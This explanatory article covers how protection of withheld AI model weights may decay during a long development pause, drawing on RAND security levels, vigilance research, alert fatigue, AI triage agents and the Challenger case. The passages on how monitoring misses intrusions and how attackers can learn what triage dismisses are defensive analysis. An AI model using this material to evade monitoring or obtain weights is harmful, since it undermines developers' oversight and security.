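# Erosion of security discipline and funding at an AI developer during a prolonged pause

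## Withheld model weights and the kinds of pause

A company that develops artificial intelligence may stop training new models, or withhold a finished one from the market, for safety, legal or commercial reasons. It must still guard its most powerful model's weights, the files that make the model work, against theft. Security may erode during a long pause as the people watching for intruders lose attention, staff get used to bending the rules, software flaws accumulate, and managers cut spending on a model that earns nothing. Security could also improve, since a company with no launch to prepare has time to repair its defences. The issue became practical in 2026, when Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, postponed a training run partly to work on security.

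### What a thief gains from a copy

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called *weights*, which encode what it has learned. Training adjusts them until the model performs well, and this takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND that supplies most of the vocabulary in this field, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

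That difference in cost makes a copy worth stealing. An attacker who has the weights needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because it is much less information and many more employees must know it. An attacker might even infer it from the structure of the weights.

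Theft also removes most of the developer's means of preventing misuse. Sella Nevo, who directed the RAND work, explained why in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A developer can monitor what customers ask of a model on its own servers, but not what anyone asks of a copy running elsewhere. Whoever holds the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

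The developer also cannot undo the loss. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can change, stolen weights keep working, and the thief can copy them at will. Leading models had already leaked by 2024. RAND cites press reports of leaks involving a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024, and it considers at least one of them an irreversible leak of a model that was near the frontier at the time.

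Stealing weights differs from copying a model through its answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes an advisory in which three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of sending millions of requests to American models and training their own models on the replies. This technique, called *distillation*, produces an imitation of the original and works only if outsiders can query the model. A developer that offers no outside access to a model largely prevents distillation, so anyone who wants the model has to break in or recruit an insider.

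*Withheld weights* are the weights of a trained model that its developer keeps but does not release or sell access to. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses one such model, an unreleased system that Anthropic calls only "Model 2". It scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model can stand in for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to invited users. Other withheld models are variants of products on sale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that developers use internally, lists versions without safety training and versions that researchers have taught to misbehave so that they can study the result. A thief would find either kind more convenient than the public product. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* treats unreleased models as the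 main thing a rival state would want to steal.

Rodriguez and Harris record Nevo's view that withheld weights can remain worth stealing during a long pause, even after newer models overtake them. He accepted that the weights lose some value where countries compete for the most capable model, though even then a theft might save the attacker years. They lose little value where the fear is misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible keeps that ability after a better one appears. If all the leading developers paused together, the weights would lose even less value, since the withheld model would stay close to the best in existence.

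### RAND's five security levels

People in the field rate how well a developer protects its weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5, which RAND built from interviews with more than 30 experts and a review of known attacks. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. They estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, then assigned each security control (a measure that prevents, detects or limits an intrusion) to the level at which the attack it counters becomes a realistic danger. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

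| Level | Attacker that the system can likely stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access rules, multifactor login, an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
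| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND's wording for SL5 is weaker than for the other levels, because it asks only that one could "plausibly" claim such protection. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a first revision of a standard for reaching it. For SL3, the middle level, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls and estimates that an organisation can implement them within six to 12 months.

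A developer that pauses cannot make up for a gap in one kind of defence by spending more on another. RAND gives the example of a well-guarded system whose owner has left a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere. A single neglected control can therefore greatly weaken security, although the independent layers at SL3 and above exist partly to contain such failures. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels, so it is less certain how much protection those levels give. Some believed that SL3 controls would hold off every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

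Developers do not publish their security level, so the available estimates come from informed outsiders. In a 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, gave a personal estimate that most leading developers were between the end of SL2 and a solid SL3, with some well below that (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). A year or so later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the leading companies roughly equivalent to SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4. Anthropic, for instance, allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 control. It also limits the rate at which data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit through the network, whereas SL4 calls for hardware enforcement.

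SL3 may be too high an estimate. The same essay describes an incident in April 2026 in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the first day of its limited release. Reaching a model is a lesser breach than copying its weights, but it does show a weakness in access control. A commentary on the company's disclosures, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)*, notes that the later review of activity records did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. The SL3 benchmark includes continuous monitoring of sensitive interactions, so a developer with that gap probably falls short of it in at least one respect.

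In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says its goal is strong protection against most attackers who try to steal weights, which means the most capable ones might still succeed. By October 2026 it had built a prototype of its main working systems under extreme security, including isolation from outside networks, but had postponed the matching physical controls. It aims to broadly harden its internal systems by July 2027.

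### Training pauses, release holds and full halts

The word "pause" covers several decisions that affect the people guarding the weights quite differently. In a *training pause*, the developer stops training new models but keeps selling its existing products. For example, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January.

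In a *release hold*, the developer keeps a finished model off the market. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* mentions that Anthropic also postponed some launches. Holds can be partial. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, a product on general sale, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that they differ in the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic thus withholds Mythos 5, the less restricted version, while earning money from the same weights through Fable 5.

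A *full halt* stops both training and sales of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. None of the 2026 pauses went that far, so the last column of the table below is an inference from what such a halt would involve.

| | Training pause | Release hold | Full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Continues from existing products | Continues, but the held model earns nothing | Frontier sales stop; the developer lives on reserves, investors or other business |
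| Staff workload | Falls for training teams; little change for those who run products | Rises at first with testing and safeguards, then falls if the hold drags on | Falls for nearly everyone except those guarding the weights |
| Running systems | Product servers run; training clusters stand idle or do other work | Products run; the held model sits in storage or serves staff and testers | Few need to run; weights can go into isolated storage |
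| People who need access to the weights | Nearly as many as before | Few if the model is in storage, more if staff use it | Potentially very few |

The lower two rows follow from the settings in which a developer has to protect its weights. RAND distinguishes training, research on trained models, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. A training pause removes only training. A release hold removes public access and outside installation for one model, while research and internal use may continue. A full halt removes training and everything that serves customers, and management decides how much research and internal use to allow. RAND observes that commercial models have to be available online at all times, which limits how far a developer can isolate them, but this limit does not apply to weights that serve no customers.

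The number of people with access matters because any of them could leak the weights, whether for money, under threat or out of conviction. In his conversation with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gave the example of a developer that lets 50 employees read the weights in full and is 98% sure of each one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 64%. With ten such employees it would be about 18%. The percentages are illustrative, and colleagues may in practice influence or watch one another, but the calculation shows how much a developer could gain by shrinking the group during a halt. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how far to go. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

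### What it means for protection to decay

Protection can fall in two ways. *Absolute decay* means the controls themselves work less well than they did when the pause began. Suppose two people review every request to copy files from the cluster that holds the weights. One of them resigns in month 8, the company does not fill the post, and the other starts approving routine requests without reading them, even though the written rule has not changed.

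*Relative decay* means that controls stay the same while attackers get better at defeating them. A developer might install every software update within 30 days, both at the start of the pause and two years later. If attackers have meanwhile learned to exploit newly announced flaws within days, the same routine leaves the weights exposed for most of each month. Anthropic concedes the general point in its roadmap, where it commits to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as they are but adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

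Let P(t, a) be the chance that an attacker of type a, making one serious attempt in month t of the pause, fails to copy the weights. This chance depends on the state of the developer's controls and on the attacker's ability. Under absolute decay, P would be lower in month 24 than in month 0 even if the attacker had learned nothing in between, whereas under relative decay it is lower only because the attacker has improved. Both can happen at once, and P can fall even while the developer strengthens its controls if attackers improve faster. RAND defines its levels by the attacker they stop, so a developer that keeps its controls as they are may drop to a lower level.

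Whether P(24, a) is higher or lower than P(0, a) may depend on the attacker. If leading developers are near SL3, a top-priority operation by a major state would probably already succeed in month 0, so decay could make little difference to it. The developer starts with real protection against criminals and disgruntled employees, so it has more protection to lose there. Improvement beyond SL3, however, would mainly help against intelligence agencies.

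A longer pause also gives attackers more time, even if no security control weakens. If the chance of a theft stayed at 1% each month, the chance of at least one theft over 24 months would be about 21%. A developer may therefore need better protection in month 24 than in month 0 to keep the total risk of a long pause within bounds.

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, so no one has yet observed how security at an AI developer changes over a two-year pause. Evidence about a pause that long has to come from theory and from other fields where people have guarded dangerous or valuable things for long periods, so any conclusion it supports about an AI developer is an inference.

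## Loss of attention among people watching for intrusions

Someone has to watch for thieves for as long as a developer holds the weights. Software records activity on the company's systems and flags what looks suspicious, but people usually decide whether a flag matters. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, and have found that people miss more signals as a watch goes on and when the signals are rare. Rarity probably matters more than tiredness in a pause that lasts for months, because people can recover from a tiring shift overnight.

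### From a log entry to a decision

Suppose an intruder has stolen an engineer's password and begins copying files from a server that holds withheld weights. The server logs each access. Monitoring software collects these logs from many machines and compares them with detection rules, such as one that flags unusually large transfers. A match sends an alert to the queue of the company's security operations centre, the team that watches for intrusions. An analyst investigates by checking, for example, where the engineer logged in from and whether anyone had scheduled a backup. The analyst either closes the alert or passes it to a more senior colleague. Security staff call this first sorting *triage*.

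Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert lets the attack continue, because the alert may never be looked at again, while an analyst who wrongly passes one on takes up a colleague's time. Analysts at a large centre process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. Often the detection rule that raised the alert has worked correctly but the activity is innocent. An engineer moving model weights to new storage could set off the same rule as a thief, and only someone who knows about the move can tell the difference.

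An attack can also go unnoticed because the server does not log the access or no rule matches it, so no analyst gets an alert. Analysts miss attacks through inattention when they never get to an alert, close it after a glance, or accept the first innocent explanation.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose the systems around the weights generate 1,000,000 events a month, of which 10 come from a real intruder. The detector catches 90% of the intruder's events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary ones. It raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so an analyst who opens one alert has less than a 1% chance of finding an intruder. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, credits Axelsson with the formal version of this argument, known as the *base-rate fallacy*,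 and describes it as a primary cause of overload in security teams two decades later.

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Detector catches every intruder event | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Detector misfires on only 0.01% of ordinary events | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Total events fall to 100,000 a month | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |

Catching more of the intruder's events barely changes the alerts an analyst sees, whereas cutting false alarms changes them a great deal. The last row matters for a paused developer because a full halt removes customers and most routine work from the systems that hold the weights. That could leave analysts with a shorter queue in which a larger share of alerts is real. A pause on training alone would have much less effect, because the product servers would keep running.

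### Detection over a single watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He published his main experiments in 1948. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes how volunteers watched a pointer move around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. They had to report when it skipped a step, which happened about once every two minutes on average. Some volunteers watched for an hour, others watched for two hours, and a third group did two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break in between.

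Detection dropped sharply around the end of the first half hour of a two-hour watch. It then stayed low and, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), kept falling more slowly. Psychologists call this fall the *vigilance decrement*. Volunteers who took a break recovered completely. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a telephone call or feedback on performance could also reduce or remove the decrement, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A security manager would therefore gain more from rotating staff than from reminding them how valuable the model weights are.

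The clock resembles watching live camera images more closely than it resembles reviewing alerts. A skipped step on the clock and a figure crossing a camera image at the edge of a data centre are both gone in a second. An alert stays in the queue until someone deals with it, and the logs behind it are usually still there the next day. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for hospital screening, where experts examine images that remain visible until they choose to move on. Experiments on searching through lasting images are therefore a closer match for analysts' work than the clock is.

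### Why people miss rare targets

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search bags. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This is the *low-frequency effect*, which psychologists usually call the low-prevalence effect. In the starting example above, 0.9% of alerts were real, which is close to the 1% in the experiment. If analysts also missed 30% of real alerts, they would wrongly close about three of the nine.

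An intruder who sets off nine alerts would still be easier to catch than one who sets off a single alert. If analysts had a 30% chance of missing each alert and judged each one independently, the chance of missing all nine would be about 1 in 50,000. Their judgments are unlikely to be independent, though, because an analyst who has accepted an innocent explanation for one alert will probably apply it to similar ones. A careful intruder might also set off only one alert.

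Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites evidence of it in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage and tumours in medical images. The effect may be stronger when targets are extremely rare. In a search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

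The best workplace test comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary work than in that session.

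*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no rise in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) did find a rise, but attributed much of it to hasty responses. Its 20 participants looked for tools among other objects. Those who could not change an answer missed 10% of tools when half the images contained one and 31% when 2% did. Those who could press a key to correct their previous answer missed 4% and 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many participants had apparently noticed the tool just after answering "no". A triage system that lets analysts easily reopen an alert might help them correct some similar errors, though analysts who spend several minutes on each alert probably make fewer of them.

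*Signal detection theory* explains how people can miss more targets without seeing any less clearly. It assumes that every item gives the observer some evidence that it is a target, and that targets give more on average than non-targets, although the two ranges overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread of the evidence. The *decision threshold* is the amount of evidence at which the observer reports a target. An observer who raises the threshold makes fewer false reports but misses more targets.

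Rarity gives an observer a reason to raise it. Suppose the evidence from both kinds of item follows a bell curve of the same width, and the observer wants to make as few errors as possible. The best threshold, measured from the average for non-targets in units of spread, is

c = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of items that are targets. With d′ = 2 and targets in half the items, c is 1 and the observer catches about 84% of targets. With targets in 1% of items, c rises to about 3.3 and the observer catches only about 10%. The observer's sensitivity has not changed, but "nothing there" has become the right answer so often that only overwhelming evidence outweighs it. Real people move their thresholds less than this, since the participants in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues still found 70% of rare targets.

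The formula gives equal weight to a miss and a false alarm. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the best threshold for targets in 1% of items would go back to 1. A developer cannot get stolen weights back, so it should want its analysts to use a much lower threshold than they would if they considered only how rare intrusions are.

Experiments on rare targets mostly fit this account. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people typically make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, which suggests a stricter threshold, and that they also stop searching sooner. Researchers disagree more about the decline during a single watch. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions that found that sensitivity itself usually fell. Critics replied that participants in many such experiments make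 so few false alarms that a stricter threshold can look like a loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that recent work points most reliably to stricter thresholds and to lapses, moments when people stop paying attention altogether. The distinction matters because a manager can shift a threshold by changing what analysts expect to find, while lapses call for rest or a change of task.

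### Alert fatigue and AI triage

Security staff use the term *alert fatigue* for what happens when a team receives more alerts than it can judge well. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening* defines a team as having alert fatigue when at least one of three quantities exceeds what the organisation tolerates: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly treat as attacks, or the decline in the quality of decisions.

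*CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage, cites the breach of the US retailer Target, where the security product raised alerts but staff missed them among the noise of other alerts. It also quotes a 2025 IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. A delay that long has many causes besides inattention, but it suggests that an intruder could remain inside a company for much of a long pause.

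Direct measurements of analysts at work are scarcer. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) cites a 2022 study of analysts' views by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, titled *99% false positives*. That study is qualitative, so the number in its title is better evidence of how the work feels than of how often detectors err. *REFINE* (2026) cites interviews by Kokulu and colleagues (2019) in which managers and analysts at security operations centres disagreed in ways that could undermine the centre's work. A manager's confidence in the monitoring may therefore be weak evidence of how many intrusions analysts miss. None of these studies tracked one team's detection rate over years.

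AI systems can now do part of the triage, but their results vary widely. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 98% of alerts correctly on one small dataset and 97.1% on another, although the second contained only five real attacks and the model missed one of them. In a harder test, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded company activity and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The agents had to search the logs for evidence themselves, whereas earlier tests had supplied selected evidence with each alert. The five common agent designs tested missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

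The agents often closed an alert because a search had returned no records, even though an empty result might only mean that they had searched in the wrong place. Asking agents to review their own decisions made them less accurate. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors. The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts.

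Those rates imply that the improved system wrongly passed on only about 1% of harmless alerts. If it performed as well on the 1,009 alerts in the earlier example, human analysts would receive nearly nine true alerts and about a dozen false ones. About two in five of the alerts they opened would be real, instead of one in 112, so the low-frequency effect should largely disappear for the analysts who remain.

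That estimate is probably optimistic for theft of weights. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules for web server errors, which fired as the attacker probed a website. A dishonest employee copying files with a valid password would leave different traces. Software does not get bored over two years, but attackers can learn which activity it dismisses, and *REFINE* argues that an organisation's criteria for a suspicious alert keep changing. Developers also do not seem close to leaving triage entirely to AI. Singh and colleagues (2025), whose work *REFINE* summarises, found that analysts used language models mainly to understand alerts and seldom to decide what to do about them.

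### From one shift to two years

Mackworth's volunteers became worse at detecting signals within half an hour and recovered after a half-hour break. Security analysts go home after each shift, so this vigilance decrement alone is no reason to expect worse detection in month 24 of a pause than in month 0, and a lasting decline would need a cause that rest does not remove.

The lasting rarity of real alerts may be one cause of the loss of attention. Klein and Feltmate describe an explanation called *probability matching*, in which people gradually adjust how often they report a target to how often targets appear. In an analysis of 30 published studies that supported this explanation, people at first overestimated how common targets were and reported too many, then became stricter. The adjustment took minutes in those experiments. Where a real intrusion turns up perhaps once a year, it might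 take months, and a night's sleep would not undo it. The hospital study by Evans and colleagues supports part of this inference, since rarity affected experts working ordinary shifts over nine months. But the study compared rare with common cancers and did not test whether detection got worse from the first month to the ninth.

A pause may not make intrusions rarer. Analysts at a developer that sells its models also see few real break-ins, so much of the loss of attention could already be present when the pause begins. It would grow afterwards only if real alerts became less frequent or if staff came to believe that nobody was trying to steal a model that isn't for sale. Probability matching also predicts that the decline would level off once people's expectations matched the true rate.

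*Habituation*, a weakening response to something that keeps happening without consequence, could reduce attention in addition to the rarity of intrusions. An analyst who has closed the same backup alert every night for a year may stop checking whether a backup is really running. Guards at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee had grown used to false alarms before protesters broke in there in 2012. Habituation affects how people respond to a particular alarm, and it can develop even while everyone still follows all the access rules.

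Staff turnover would also weaken detection, because analysts need local knowledge to tell innocent activity from an attack, and some of that knowledge is lost whenever one resigns. If a team of eight lost a quarter of its original members each year, only four or five would remain after two years. New analysts might partly make up for this by being more suspicious, since people who are new to a search tend to overestimate how common targets are. But they would also pass on more harmless alerts, and colleagues who tired of these might teach them to be less careful.

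### Planted threats and unannounced exercises

If analysts miss real alerts because they rarely see one, a developer can add artificial ones. Airports in many countries already do this. Their X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a gun or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag, and screeners who spot it learn that it was artificial. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that airports use these *planted test threats* mainly to train staff and monitor performance, and that screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

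The same researchers tested whether planted targets also improve detection of real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 images for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the images contained a real target. The researchers added 50 images with feedback, either scattered through the task with a T in every one or grouped in the middle with a T in half of them. Both versions significantly increased the share of real targets that participants found, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Further experiments suggested that planted targets work because people come to believe targets are more common. Detection improved little for real targets that looked unlike the planted ones.

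Many other remedies have failed or given mixed results. Becker and colleagues note that the effect persisted when people were made to wait before answering, recorded on video, or shown which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven changes Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. The evidence for a second reader is also mixed. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. A developer that already has two analysts review every alert about its weights might therefore gain less from planted tests than one that relies on a single analyst.

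In a security operations centre, a planted test could be false log entries that imitate someone copying weights at night. Adding 50 such alerts a month to the 1,009 in the earlier example would raise the share that look like real attacks from 0.9% to 5.6%. The search experiments suggest that the tests would need to cover many kinds of theft, since analysts who see only planted night-time transfers may get better only at spotting those. Analysts should also not find out that an alert was a test until they have decided what to do with it, because otherwise they may start treating real alarms as drills.

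Planted tests also let the developer measure its analysts' detection rate, which it cannot do with real attacks because it never learns about the ones they miss. If a team caught 45 of 50 planted alerts in the first month and 35 of 50 a year later, that would be good evidence of absolute decay, provided the tests had not become harder.

A planted alert skips logging and detection, so it cannot reveal that a server keeps no log or that a detection rule no longer works. An unannounced intrusion exercise tests every step from logging to the final decision. The developer hires specialists to try to reach the weights and does not tell the people on watch. Such exercises take far more effort than planted alerts, and a team that faces one or two a year would still regard real attacks as rare. Their main value for attention may be the realistic traces of attempted theft that the specialists leave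 behind, which the developer can copy into its planted tests for the following months.

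## How broken security rules become normal practice

An analyst can spot a thief copying model weights only if copying them is unusual. Once a developer has let a dozen people bypass its access rule, one more copy attracts little notice. The US sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the name *normalization of deviance* to the way people come to accept breaking a rule because no harm has followed. It can happen even when people are fully alert and record and approve every step. Vaughan developed the idea from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when NASA was under heavy pressure to keep launching. A paused developer has fewer launches to rush, so whether the idea applies there largely depends on whether rules also loosen during long quiet periods.

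### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed every joint between segments, with the second as a backup for the first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, so any burn mark was a failure by the original standard.

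Engineers found burn damage after the second shuttle flight and after many later ones. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) describes how people inside NASA came to accept it. When an anomaly appeared, engineers found a reason to tolerate it. After the next flight came back safely, they judged new anomalies against the damage they had already tolerated. The commission's record shows this pattern over several years.

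| Date | What engineers found | Why managers tolerated it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–79 | In a pressure test, the joints opened under load instead of closing | Thiokol did not expect the movement to cause serious problems | Thiokol kept the basic design, although NASA engineers called its position "completely unacceptable" |
| November 1981 | First burn damage in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Thiokol blamed holes in the protective putty | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
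| December 1982 to March 1983 | Tests showed that the backup ring might not seal once pressure rose | Managers believed it would still work in nearly all cases | NASA waived its own rule requiring a backup |
| February 1984 | Damage to two rings on one flight | Thiokol calculated that damage could not get deep enough to stop a ring sealing | Reviewers approved the next flight and accepted that some damage might occur |
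| January 1985 | Hot gas got past the first ring on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" | Flights continued |
| April to July 1985 | One first ring never sealed, and the gas also damaged its backup | NASA blamed a leak test at too low a pressure | The project manager imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger launched with its booster joints at 31°F, compared with 53°F on the coldest earlier flight. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

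The 1984 decision shows how far the standard had moved. Thiokol had calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a ring had still sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing. Managers treated the difference as a safety margin, although the design had allowed for no damage. Just over a year later, engineers opened a joint and found a ring with 0.171 inches gone. Thiokol had calculated the maximum on the assumption that the ring would seal, and this one had not. Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that NASA staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

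In *System Effects*, a later chapter that compares Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, Vaughan argues that the warnings looked much less alarming at the time. An undamaged flight often followed a damaged one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some damage arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur, while other damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the rocket was behaving as predicted. One of NASA's precautions probably made damage more frequent. Engineers had raised the pressure of the leak test to make sure that the rings sealed, but the higher pressure blew holes in the putty. Only one of the first nine flights had damaged rings at a joint between segments, compared with more than half of the flights after the change.

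NASA also needed to keep to its schedule to secure funding from Congress. Vaughan notes that NASA always stopped flying for a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for an ambiguous one. Safety officials depended on the project engineers for information, so they mostly received a conclusion that the problem was acceptable. She calls this *structural secrecy*, because an organisation's structure can obscure a danger without anyone hiding it.

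The commission put more weight on a failure to communicate. It quotes NASA's chief engineer, who said he would have insisted on a design change if he had known that the backup was unreliable. Vaughan replies that people throughout the agency knew about the damage and that the question is how they judged the risk. If the commission is right, a paused developer mainly needs to tell its executives about every exception to its access rules. If Vaughan is right, a monthly report stating that managers have reviewed and approved all exceptions could be accurate and still leave executives unaware of the danger.

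### Drift under cost and workload pressure

In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a more gradual process that needs no dramatic anomaly or formal waiver. He pictured everyday work as taking place within three limits: the points at which the organisation runs out of money, staff have more work than they will accept, and accidents happen. Managers cut whatever looks wasteful to keep costs down, and staff find quicker ways to do the job to keep their workload down. Both tend to bring the work closer to the point where accidents happen. People notice high costs and long hours every week, but they may not see the accident limit until they have crossed it.

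Extra layers of defence can make that limit harder to see. At a developer that meets RAND's SL3, a thief has to get through two independent layers. An engineer who switches off one of them to save time notices no ill effect, because the other still works. A colleague on another team may then relax the second layer for a similar reason, so that each relies on a protection the other has weakened or removed.

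A pause changes these pressures but may not reduce them overall. A full halt removes most of the pressure to launch, but it adds pressure to cut costs, and remaining staff may have to take over the duties of colleagues who have left. Researchers may also ask for more access to the withheld weights, because their findings could determine whether the pause can end. If only training is paused, the teams that run existing products face much the same deadlines as before.

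### A temporary permission that never ends

In a hypothetical case, a developer lets only five named people read the weights of a withheld model, each with a colleague present. In month 2 of the pause, a safety researcher asks to run several hundred experiments, which would take a year in supervised sessions. The head of security grants her unsupervised access for 30 days and writes down the reason. The study overruns, and in month 3 the head of security renews the permission, noting that the first 30 days passed without incident.

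Two of her colleagues ask for the same terms in month 5. The head of security approves both because their requests match the existing permission. Four more researchers then get the same permission. Monthly renewals have become a chore, so in month 8 the company makes them quarterly. The head of security resigns in month 11, and a successor assumes that someone has checked the seven permissions on the list and renews them all at once. In month 14, an administrator sets the software to renew them automatically. By month 18, 12 people can read the weights, seven of them unsupervised, and two of the seven now work on projects unrelated to the model.

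Each decision looked reasonable given the one before. In month 2, the head of security would probably have refused to give seven researchers permanent unsupervised access.

The change creates a considerable risk. If each person can be trusted with 98% confidence, Nevo's illustrative figure, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five people and about 22% with 12. This calculation leaves out the loss of supervision, which makes a leak easier. Monitoring also becomes less effective, because an unsupervised read of the whole model would have been a clear sign of trouble in month 1 but happens every day by month 18.

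The developer also gets less warning than NASA did. Engineers recovered the boosters after nearly every flight and could measure how much of each ring had burned away. An unsupervised account that nobody has yet abused leaves no such damage to inspect. Even a theft may leave little trace, because the thief copies the file and the original stays where it was.

### A simulation of how compliance fades

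Vaughan's explanation relies partly on the pressure to launch. *A Framework for Human Factors in Information Security* (Gonzalez and Sawicka, 2002) describes a computer model in which compliance fades without that pressure. Kim, an imaginary university employee, does one security task, such as installing updates, every 14 days when left to herself. When hackers begin to target the university, her employer tells her to do one a day.

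The model follows two main quantities, the risk that Kim perceives, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the number of security tasks she does per day. A successful attack raises her perceived risk sharply, and time without one lowers it. Her perceived risk determines how many tasks a day she would like to do:

preferred tasks per day = 1/14 + (1 − 1/14) × f(perceived risk)

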